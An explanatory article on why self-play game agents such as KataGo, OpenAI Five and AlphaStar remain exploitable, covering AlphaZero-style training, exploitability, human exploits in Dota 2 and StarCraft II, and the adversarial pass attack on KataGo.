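# Why self-play with a perfect referee still leaves exploitable gaps

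## Self-play, the referee and what it means for an agent to be exploitable

Self-play trains a game-playing program against current or earlier copies of itself. In its purest form, it needs no human games to learn from. It needs a referee, a program that applies the rules and decides who won. For a board game, the referee can be perfect, meaning that it never makes a mistake about the rules. Self-play has produced programs far stronger than any human at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and forms of it have trained agents for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II to the level of top human players.

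Some of these programs also lose to opponents that play badly. The clearest case is KataGo, an open-source engine that beats professionals at Go, the board game in which two players take turns to place stones, surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network solely to beat KataGo. An agent trained only to beat one fixed opponent is usually called an adversary, and the opponent is called its victim. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against a setting of KataGo that the researchers judged to be well above the best human player. Yet it loses to beginners, including one of the researchers, a novice at Go.

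Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, so every engine, including KataGo, must have weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues point out. But the adversary that beat KataGo needed surprisingly little compute, about 14% of what went into KataGo, and it never became a competent Go player. One would expect tens of millions of self-play games to have exposed a weakness this easy to find and trained it away.

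### The self-play loop

Most strong Go engines, including KataGo, follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a board position as input and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for every legal move. The value is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result from that position. At the start of training, the weights are random, so neither output is useful.

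Before each move the program searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, by walking down from the current position and choosing at every fork the move with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's formula for the score of a move m:

V(m) + 1.1 × P(m) × √N / (1 + N(m))

V(m) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move m, P(m) is the move's probability under the policy, N(m) is the number of earlier walks through it, and N is the number of walks through all the moves available from the same position. The first term is larger for moves that have led to better positions so far, and the second is larger for moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has not yet tried much. When a walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds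 it to the tree and updates the averages along the path.

An engine's visits are the number of positions it examines in this way before a move. AlphaZero used 800 in training. More visits make an engine stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits.

The program plays out a whole game like this, with the same network choosing the moves for both sides. When the game ends, the referee scores the final position as z = −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Every position from the game now becomes a training example with two targets. The value output should have been z. The policy output should have matched q, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

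(z − v)² − q · log p + λ‖θ‖²

where v and p are the value and policy outputs and the last term keeps the weights small. Because the search usually picks better moves than the raw policy does, copying the search improves the policy, a better policy improves the next search, and the loop goes round again. For Go, AlphaZero kept this up for 34 hours and 21 million games, after which it took 60 games out of 100 from a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, that had trained for three days.

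The same training method worked for chess and shogi, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. What a network has learned comes from the games it played.

The training signal in self-play is sparse. Wu describes it as "only one noisy binary result per entire game", so a couple of hundred moves share one result, and it takes many games to work out which of them mattered. The search also depends on the network it is supposed to improve, since a move with a policy probability near zero gets hardly any visits. Designers add noise to counter this. In KataGo, a quarter of the probability on the moves at the start of each search is random. The noise did not always help. In informal tests, Wu saw it land on a good move, the first evaluation come out badly, and the search drop the move permanently. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits on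 any move at the start of the search that has received at least one.

### What a perfect referee certifies

AlphaZero has what Silver and colleagues call "perfect knowledge of the game rules". It uses this knowledge to work out which position follows from a move, to tell when a game is over, and to score the ending. So every game that reaches its end gives training a correct result. This is a better signal than most machine learning gets, because there is no human grader to flatter and no approximate score to inflate.

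A perfect referee applies the rules exactly as programmed. At the end of a human game of Go, the players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which AlphaZero and KataGo both trained on in some version, the program counts the board automatically, without any such agreement. An engine can therefore lose a game that any club player would have awarded to it, even though the referee made no mistake.

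The referee's guarantee covers only the results of finished games. The network's value output for a position in the middle of a game is an estimate generalised from the results of other games, so it is not guaranteed to be correct. A correct result also does not mean that the winner played well. If both copies of the agent have the same blind spot and neither exploits it, the referee still correctly awards the game to one of them, and the blind spot persists into the next round of training.

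The referee also judges only games that were played. AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go, at a couple of hundred moves each, come to roughly a few billion positions, or a few trillion including those its search looked at. Go has approximately 10^172 possible states. For nearly all of them, the network still gives a confident-looking pair of outputs that no result from the referee has ever tested.

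### Best responses and exploitability

In game theory, a two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. Go is an example, and Dota 2 nearly is, because its ten players form two teams whose members win or lose together. We write u(π, σ) for the average payoff to a player who follows strategy π against an opponent who follows strategy σ. The best response to π, written b(π), is the σ that minimizes u(π, σ). It can do terribly against every other opponent.

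A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium yields the same average payoff, the value of the game V, and a player with an equilibrium strategy gets at least V on average against any opponent whatever. Exploitability is the amount by which a strategy falls short of that:

exploitability(π) = V − u(π, b(π))

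Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it this way for each of the two player positions and then average the results. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) points out that the measure traditionally applies only to two-player zero-sum games, where a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. No efficient method is known for finding one in games with more players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero.

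Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through. Score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. Now take a player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always makes the same choice does as follows:

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average score for the opponent |
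|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% | 30% | −0.1 |
| Paper | 50% | 20% | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 30% | 50% | −0.2 |

The best response is constant paper, and the player's exploitability is 0.3 points a game. Against a copy of itself, however, the player breaks even: 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0. In a symmetric game, any strategy breaks even against its own copy. This player, the equilibrium player and a player who always chooses rock all score 0 in self-play, so nobody could tell them apart from those scores.

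Someone with the individual games, sorted by move, could do better. Paper earned 0.3 a game and the other two moves lost, so a learner would shift towards paper. Self-play improves a player through such shifts. But rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, and this player tries all of them. The winning reply to a Go engine may be a plan that runs over a hundred moves. If neither copy ever carries out that plan, the learner has no record of how well it works.

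Low exploitability protects an agent against strong opponents, but it doesn't mean the agent will beat weak ones by a lot. Timbers and colleagues observe that the equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors only ties on average with someone who always plays rock, even though that opponent is easy to beat.

### Average-case and worst-case strength

Most claims about an engine's strength describe its average performance against the opponents it happened to meet. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which fits one number to each player so that the gap between two numbers predicts the win rate between them. On the standard scale, a gap of 400 points corresponds to about ten wins in eleven games. One number per player cannot represent a non-transitive cycle, such as the one in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.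 No assignment of ratings predicts all four results.

Exploitability measures worst-case strength, which can differ greatly from how well a program does in matches against other programs. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other in every match (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested two of those three programs, along with some older ones, against a simple counter-strategy that had access to each program's action probabilities and looked only one action ahead. It won several big blinds per hand, roughly a hundred times the margin between the top programs. A player who folds every hand immediately loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, so every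 program they tested was more exploitable than a player who always folds.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, write that AlphaZero-style search does well when both players see everything but cannot minimise exploitability in games such as poker, where some cards are hidden. Go has no hidden information, so this limitation cannot explain KataGo's weaknesses. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give further reasons to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit: Go engines are far above human level on average, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is inherently adversarial.

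In games like Go and chess, the formula is also a rather coarse measure. These games have no dice or hidden cards, so an engine that always answers a position in the same way either loses to some line of play or does not. Timbers and colleagues compare two chess players, a strong one that a single clever line can beat and one that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is clearly the better player.

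For that reason researchers also ask how much computing it takes to find an exploit. Tseng and colleagues measure the computing used to train a winning adversary, often as a fraction of the computing used to train the victim. Winning half the games never requires a fraction above one, since a second copy of the victim would win half. They also ask whether a person of ordinary skill would have avoided the blunder if they had taken over at the critical moment. Wang and colleagues add a test to distinguish an exploit from generally stronger play, which is that the adversary should beat the victim but lose to some player that the victim beats. By that test, training a better engine than KataGo would not count as an attack on KataGo.

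### Why a trained adversary gives only a lower bound

Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the true best response, which means searching the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points. The no-limit version has around 10^160, and Go has about 10^170. The computation is even less feasible for StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which most of the enemy's movements are hidden.

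Researchers can freeze the agent's policy and train an adversary against it. The frozen agent is just part of the environment, so the two-player game becomes a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. The adversary's average score, minus the value of perfect play, is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because no legal strategy can do better than the best response. In Go, for example, perfect play is worth half the games when the two sides alternate colours. If an adversary wins 97% of them, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

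A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Timbers and colleagues first tested their method on games small enough to compute the exact answer, against an opponent that moved at random. Their neural-network adversary recovered 94% of the true exploitability in the bluffing game Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker. They then tested the method on an AlphaZero-style chess agent they had trained themselves. The adversary beat an early version of the agent but failed against later ones. They explained that it never won a game against the later versions, so it had nothing to learn from. But the finished agent was certainly beatable, since it could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine.

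A more thorough search for exploits helps somewhat. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with games among thousands of agents, trains three best responses by different methods and keeps the most successful, but still labels the result a lower bound. Training an adversary for longer also tends to help. In experiments that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports, an adversary trained to convergence eventually won more than half its games against the policies from every method compared, including league training, in which agents train against a population of opponents.

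Researchers give four main explanations for why gaps this easy to exploit survive so much self-play. The first is that the gaps are a mark of immature play and shrink as agents get stronger, as one would expect from proofs about idealised self-play. The second is that two copies of the same agent rarely steer a game into the positions where both would go wrong, so training hardly ever visits them. The third is that the network learned a rule that gives the right answer in ordinary games and the wrong one on unusual shapes. The fourth is that the agent's opponents lack variety, and that it needs rivals whose purpose is to find its weaknesses.

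## What players found against the Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents

Some of the earliest evidence of these gaps came from professionals and amateurs who played against OpenAI's Dota 2 agents and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, between 2017 and 2019. Some players looked for any trick that would beat the agents, whether or not it would work on a good human. OpenAI retired its last Dota 2 agent from competition in April 2019, and by that October DeepMind considered its StarCraft II challenge complete.

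### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players have bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. Each base sends out waves of creeps, weak soldiers that no player controls. Creeps walk towards the enemy base along fixed routes called lanes and attack whatever they meet, including defensive towers. Each team sees only the areas around its own units and buildings. The game software tracks the full state of the game and determines the winner, so it serves as the referee.

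OpenAI began with a smaller version of Dota 2, also used in some tournaments, in which one hero faces another in a single lane. A player wins by killing the enemy hero twice or by destroying its tower. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the bot learned by self-play, without imitating humans or using a tree search like AlphaZero's. In August 2017 it beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, on the main stage of The International, the game's annual world championship.

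OpenAI's Dota 2 bot lost a game to a professional known as Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand is a cheap item that stores charges and releases them to heal the hero. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how Pajkatt baited the bot into a fight and then used the wand to heal. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it misjudged this one because it had never played against someone with an early wand.

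OpenAI's engineers had approved a few dozen item builds (sets of items to buy), and the copies of the bot that played each other in training used only those. None included an early wand, so more self-play would not have helped. The engineers added an early wand to the list, and that Thursday the bot beat Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0.

Another weakness from that week did come up in self-play. On Wednesday, the newest version was losing a lot of health to the first wave of creeps. The team considered going back to an older version, then noticed that the bot was making itself look weak to lure its opponent, another copy of itself, into attacking. With further self-play, the copies learned to counter the lure, and the bot stopped using it.

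OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, where visitors played more than 1,000 games against it, trying to win by any means possible. OpenAI sorted the strategies that worked into three types.

In creep pulling, the player ran past the bot's outer towers to where its creeps appear and got them to chase the player's hero. The player repeated this with each new wave until dozens of creeps were chasing the hero around the map. With the bot's creeps out of the lane, the player's creeps gradually wore down the bot's tower. The bot had learned to fight a hero in the lane, so an opponent who left the lane and won by attrition was very different from anything it had encountered.

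Other players used a speed rush. They spent their starting gold on an orb of venom, which makes a hero's attacks slow the enemy, and a wind lace, which makes the hero faster. At level one, they could run the bot down and kill it, and then needed one more kill to win. OpenAI expected to fix this in much the same way as the wand, which suggests that training had not included this build either.

The level-one kill took the most skill. A raze is a spell that damages everything at a set distance in front of the hero. Several players killed the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five razes in quick succession, presumably faster than it had learned to expect from its copies. OpenAI put these players between 6,000 and 7,000 on the game's rating scale, where 58% of players are below 3,000. Winning this way is close to playing better than the bot, whereas creep pulling would be a poor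 plan against a person who knew how to respond.

Some tricks failed, such as one player's attempt to distract the bot by sending couriers, the units that normally carry items to a hero, at it. OpenAI thought it could fix all three exploits in the one-on-one game. It was more cautious about the team game, where it expected strange situations to be a normal part of play and an agent would have to cope with ones it had never seen.

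### OpenAI Five's losses and its win over the world champions

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a team game, with a copy of the same neural network controlling each hero. A game of about 45 minutes involves roughly 20,000 decisions, compared with 150 moves in Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agent trained mostly against its latest version and sometimes against older ones. The agent received rewards for winning and for intermediate events such as collecting resources. Berner and colleagues think the intermediate rewards probably influenced its style, so a weakness in OpenAI Five could come from those rewards as well as from self-play.

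OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, lost three public games in August 2018. One loss came in a match against a team of strong players, four of whom had played professionally. The agent won the first two games in under 25 minutes each, and the audience then picked its heroes for the third. Before that game started, the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% (OpenAI, 2018), and it lost after 36 minutes. The audience had deliberately chosen a bad line-up, and the network's estimate reflected that, so the loss did not expose a blind spot.

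The other two losses came at The International later that month. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, won in 51 minutes and a team of Chinese stars won in 45. In both games the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. Only six days before, OpenAI had started training it under a new rule that replaced each hero's invulnerable courier with a single vulnerable one for the whole team. The extra couriers had kept heroes supplied with healing items, which let the agent attack almost constantly. OpenAI did not believe the change caused the defeats.

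PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) describes an agent that did well in fights but fell behind when it had to move around the map and take objectives. It roughly kept up with the humans in kills but rarely in gold. The two human teams seem to have won by being better at the game. PC Gamer also reports that both teams spent time trapping the agent's heroes in situations it had not learned to escape. This is closer to an exploit, although neither team seems to have needed it to win.

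OpenAI then trained the agent for longer, using eight times as much computing in total. OpenAI (2019) reports that the new version had a 99.9% win rate against the 2018 version. On 13 April 2019, the new version beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Dotabuff (2019) attributes the win mostly to correct split-second decisions, such as which enemy to attack and how long a hero could survive in a fight. From about level nine, the agent also paid gold to revive most dead heroes immediately. This kept the whole team on the map, although in human players it is usually a sign of frustration.

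The match used a restricted version of the game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17. Berner and colleagues also left out items that let one player control several units at once, and fixed scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items. OpenAI had spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The agent's play with the added heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match. The restrictions reduced both what the agent had to learn and what its opponents could try, since the unusual abilities and combinations of 100 heroes were unavailable.

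After the match, an interviewer asked OG's captain, N0tail, whether the team could win at least one of five more games. N0tail was sure they could, and thought that with 50 games they would "start winning very very reliably" (Irpan, 2019). He believed the agent had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with vision, meaning which parts of the map each side can see. OpenAI was about to let the public play, and Irpan expected someone to find an easy strategy that the agent could not handle.

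### The Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play OpenAI Five online in an event called the Arena. One of OpenAI's stated aims was to learn "to what extent OpenAI Five is exploitable". Berner and colleagues report 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. The agent won 7,215 of them (99.4%) and lost 42, to 29 teams.

That rate includes 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Without them, the agent won 4,075 games and lost 42, a win rate of about 99.0%. Most of the teams that quit were probably losing, as Berner and colleagues say, so it is reasonable to count those games as wins for the agent. But those games provide little evidence about exploits, because a team that leaves after a few minutes has hardly tested the agent.

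The agent's learning was off throughout, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so every team faced the same opponent and could repeat whatever had worked. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that it took 459 games, or just over six hours, for anyone to win. The first winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. After 1,000 games, only three teams had won.

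The Dota 2 bot's 42 losses were concentrated among a few teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games in a row, and only three others won three in a row. The first team had clearly found something that worked, because if humans had the same 1% chance of winning every game, the chance of winning any given ten in a row would be 1 in 10^20.

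According to ONE Esports, the players avoided team fights, where the agent was strongest, and split up to attack buildings in different lanes. They also killed the agent's creeps before the creeps could reach the players' base. In Dota 2, a building takes far less damage when no enemy creeps are near it, so the agent's heroes could make little progress against the base. The players used invisibility, which the agent handled badly, to attack a building and get away before the agent's heroes could catch them. Once the agent's Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly because they had bought items that do extra damage to buildings and the agent was slow to come back and defend it.

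This strategy looks like an exploit because it was repeatable and relied on specific weaknesses. The agent was bad at dealing with invisible heroes and slow to protect the building whose destruction loses the game. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, acknowledged some of this at the time. ONE Esports quotes him as saying that the scripted parts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", while the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility.

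The exploit was not easy, however. GamesBeat counts 115 players who beat the agent, with an average rating of 6,500, far above the typical player's. Nobody showed that beginners could win by copying the method, whereas the adversary that beats KataGo plays worse than a beginner. OpenAI found the lack of easy exploits encouraging.

The players also had very little time to find a weakness and practise using it, since the average team played just over two games. Even if all 7,257 games had lasted 45 minutes, they would add up to about seven and a half months of play. OpenAI Five averaged 250 years of self-play a day in training, so it played that much in less than four minutes. Given how few attempts people had, one team's ten straight wins seem more informative than OpenAI Five's overall win rate of 99%. According to GamesBeat, the teams that won at least once won 24% of all their games. That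 figure is biased upwards because it leaves out every team that never won, but it shows how far some teams' results can be from an average over thousands of casual teams. N0tail had predicted that a good team with enough games would start to win reliably, and at least one team did.

### How MaNa beat AlphaStar

A game of StarCraft II usually has two players, who act continuously instead of taking turns. Each chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. The players gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the opponent. They have to send out scouts to see what the opponent is doing. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the game to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best. The AlphaStar agent first learned to imitate human games, then trained in a league of agents that played one another.

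In December 2018 AlphaStar won five games out of five against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, the only race AlphaStar could use. A week later it won five out of five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist. Each game was against a different agent from the league, so a player who spotted a mistake in one game could exploit it in the next only if the new agent made it too. Fortune (2019) quotes a post in which TLO stressed how hard it was to face an opponent that played nothing like a human and that MaNa had never met.

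The agents also had a physical advantage. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) compared actions per minute during battles. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar had bursts of nearly 500 or more, all of them precise. Korzekwa was not confident that any of the human professionals in the comparison went above 400 to 450. An army under such fine control can win fights it should lose, so bad decisions may have gone unpunished in December.

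MaNa played one more game, live, on 24 January 2019, against a new version of AlphaStar. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best* reports that AlphaStar had the stronger start, with a better economy and a large army of Stalkers, fast walking units that can shoot at ground and air targets. MaNa then flew a transport carrying a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and threatened to unload them. AlphaStar brought its army home to defend, and MaNa picked up the units and moved out of range. When the army set off again, the transport returned, and the army turned back once more.

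MaNa repeated this several times. A human would probably have left a few Stalkers to defend the base and carried on with the attack, but AlphaStar kept bringing back nearly its whole army, so MaNa could largely control where that army went. The raids gave MaNa enough time to build Immortals, heavily armoured units effective against Stalkers. MaNa then attacked, AlphaStar's army responded indecisively, and MaNa won.

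Accounts differ about which of MaNa's units distracted AlphaStar. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) credits his Stalkers, while others credit the transport and the Immortals. Synced agrees that AlphaStar "made the same mistake over and over again".

Korzekwa considers three possible reasons for the loss. One is the new version's more limited view of the map. The December agents received information about the whole visible map at once. The January agent saw about one screen at a time, as a human does, and had to use actions to move the camera. Korzekwa observed that it seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to divide its army. An agent that cannot watch its base and its attack at the same time could well make this mistake.

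DeepMind, however, rated the camera version above 7,000, almost level with a version that saw the whole map and above its own estimates for both professionals. The agents' ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents, so if few of those agents raided bases the way MaNa did, the camera version could have had a high rating and still been helpless against such raids.

Another possible reason is a lack of training. The January agent had trained for seven days, half as long as the league that produced MaNa's earlier opponents. Korzekwa estimates that it had about as much training as the agents that played TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their games against the agents that later beat MaNa. The January agent may therefore have been weaker than MaNa's earlier opponents. Still, agents with about that much training had beaten TLO five times in a row, though he was playing an unfamiliar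 race.

AlphaStar may also have had this flaw all along, and MaNa may have needed several games to find it. By January MaNa had played AlphaStar five times and had spent five weeks with the chance to think about those games. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the shorter training mattered most, but finds it hard to rule out that the flaw was already there. An agent learns to defend against the tactics its training opponents use, and Korzekwa could not tell whether any agent in the league had used raids like MaNa's. One game is not enough to show which explanation is right. Trying the same raids on the December agents would have been the obvious test.

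### AlphaStar on the public ladder

In July 2019 DeepMind entered AlphaStar on the European ladder, the online system that ranks StarCraft II players and matches them with others of similar strength. AlphaStar now had to use the camera, had stricter limits on its speed, and could play all three races. Players could opt in to being matched against it, but DeepMind used anonymous accounts, so they did not know when they were playing it.

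In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested three snapshots of the agent from different stages of training. The final one, after 44 days of league training, played 30 games with each race. It reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the ladder's top division. It won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

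This is good evidence of average strength, which is what Vinyals and colleagues wanted to measure. A rating is easiest to interpret if a player's chances stay roughly the same from game to game, and AlphaStar's would not have if opponents had known they were facing it and had studied it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Teams in the Arena knew who their opponent was and could play it repeatedly, while the ladder test prevented both as far as possible.

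DeepMind did not entirely succeed in hiding AlphaStar. After about 50 games, players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and replays showed actions that would be very hard for a human to perform. According to Scientific American, DeepMind then began to switch accounts regularly to keep the agent hidden. Players kept posting replays of opponents they believed were AlphaStar, partly because these opponents never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that all strong human players use to select units.

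Korzekwa looked at some of these replays in September 2019 and found mistakes that skilled humans almost never make. The suspected agents blocked themselves into their own base with buildings, crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a well-placed enemy, and stuck with failing plans. Korzekwa thought these mistakes were similar to the one MaNa had exploited, and took them as a sign that the agents tended not to learn defences against such tricks. The evidence is fairly weak because the players were guessing whom they had faced, people are more likely to share a replay in which something odd happens, and some of the games probably involved earlier snapshots of the agents.

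Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland who organises a yearly StarCraft competition for programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft system so far but still had weaknesses, including vulnerability to strategies it had not seen before. He also thought it was not close to the level of a world champion. AlphaStar lost 29 of 90 games to good players, so it clearly had weaknesses, but many of them may be the ordinary weaknesses of a player who could still improve, which makes it a less striking case than KataGo.

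The tests also differed in how much chance they gave people to find an exploit and use it again:

| Agent and test | Who searched for exploits | For how long | Was the agent frozen? | Was the exploit repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-on-one Dota 2 bot, 2017 | Visitors to The International, by any means possible | More than 1,000 games | Not reported | Yes, three types |
| OpenAI Five in the Arena, 2019 | 3,193 public teams, some of which shared what they found | 7,257 games in just over three days | Yes | Yes, one team won ten games in a row |
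| AlphaStar against MaNa, January 2019 | One professional, who had played five earlier agents | One game | Only one game, so it made no difference | Several times within the game, with no rematch |
| AlphaStar (final version) on the ladder, 2019 | Opponents who did not know that they were facing it | 90 games | Yes | Not measured |

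## What trained adversaries found against KataGo and other Go engines

Players in the Arena had just over three days to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five. Go players had years with KataGo, which came out in 2019. Many of them, including professionals, play against it and use it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues reported two weaknesses in 2022 and 2023 that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited before. A trained adversary can play a million games against the same frozen engine, and it doesn't start with a human's ideas about which moves are worth trying.

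### Capture, life and scoring

In Go, Black and White place their stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, then takes it off the board.

A completely surrounded group can survive if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it, which the rules don't allow. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, meaning that the opponent could capture it at any time. Good players normally leave dead stones alone and play somewhere more useful. But if the surrounding stones are also in danger, each side tries to capture the other first, and the result often depends on which group has more liberties.

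A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, players get a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in a region bordered only by their stones. White also gets a bonus, 6.5 points in these experiments, because Black moves first.

Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a region that borders stones of both colours counts for nobody, so a few dead stones can cancel a large territory if the opponent doesn't capture them. Before counting, KataGo's slightly more forgiving version of the rules removes enemy stones from territory enclosed by pass-alive groups, which are groups that the opponent could never capture even if their owner passed every turn.

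### Training a network to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker can run a copy of the engine, give it any position and read its outputs, but cannot see the network's weights. Anyone with an open-source or commercial engine has this access.

The attack adapted KataGo's own training method, replacing self-play with a procedure called victim-play, in which the adversary plays a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary trained only on positions where it was its turn to move. Training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

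The adversary also needed a different search. In self-play, an engine uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, which is sensible because the opponent has the same network. Against KataGo, the adversary would be preparing for replies that KataGo would never choose. So on KataGo's turns in the search tree, the adversary's search samples a reply from KataGo's policy. On its own turns, it scores moves with the usual formula. It averages values only over finished games and positions where the adversary is to move.

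This version treats KataGo as if it always chose moves directly from its policy, without searching. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search for each KataGo move it simulates, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the faster version and kept the more accurate one for tests.

Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network with random weights because the attacker isn't supposed to see KataGo's. They also hoped that a random start would lead it towards KataGo's weaknesses instead of ordinary good play. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network, and needed about a fiftieth of the computing to evaluate a position.

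A random network loses almost every game to KataGo, and an adversary that never wins has little to learn from. This problem stopped Timbers and colleagues in chess. KataGo-style networks also learn to predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game, which helped the adversary learn even from games it lost. It also helped to train the adversary against gradually stronger opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early one and move on to the next once it won more than half its games. When it reached the strongest network, the researchers made that network harder to beat by gradually increasing its visits.

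### The pass attack

The first version of the paper, from November 2022, reported only one attack. The adversary secures a single corner and lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board. It then places some stones that KataGo could easily capture inside KataGo's area and passes. KataGo passes too, and the game ends. The empty points in KataGo's area count for neither player because they also border the adversary's leftover stones, while the adversary gets its whole corner.

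The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. The adversary had played about 92,000 games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

KataGo's estimates in these games were badly wrong. Wang and colleagues looked at 250 games, in 247 of which KataGo passed and lost. After its final move, KataGo always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted a 98.6% chance that the adversary would win, close to the true rate of 98.8%. A neural network can evidently learn to evaluate such positions, though KataGo's had not.

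Even some crude strategies worked against KataGo when it played without search. A program that played random legal moves as close to the edge as possible won 45% of its games as White, mostly because of the bonus points White gets for moving second. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

A little search stopped the attack. When KataGo had 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of its games, or 88% if it used the accurate but more compute-intensive model of KataGo's search. At 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% even with the accurate model, and at 32 the attack no longer worked. People rarely run KataGo with so few visits.

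Many Go players objected that the attack relied on a scoring technicality. Two human players would have removed the leftover stones before counting, and KataGo would then have won by a huge margin. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, some commenters also argued that KataGo had trained under rules closer to the human ones, so the researchers had made it play a different game from the one it had learned.

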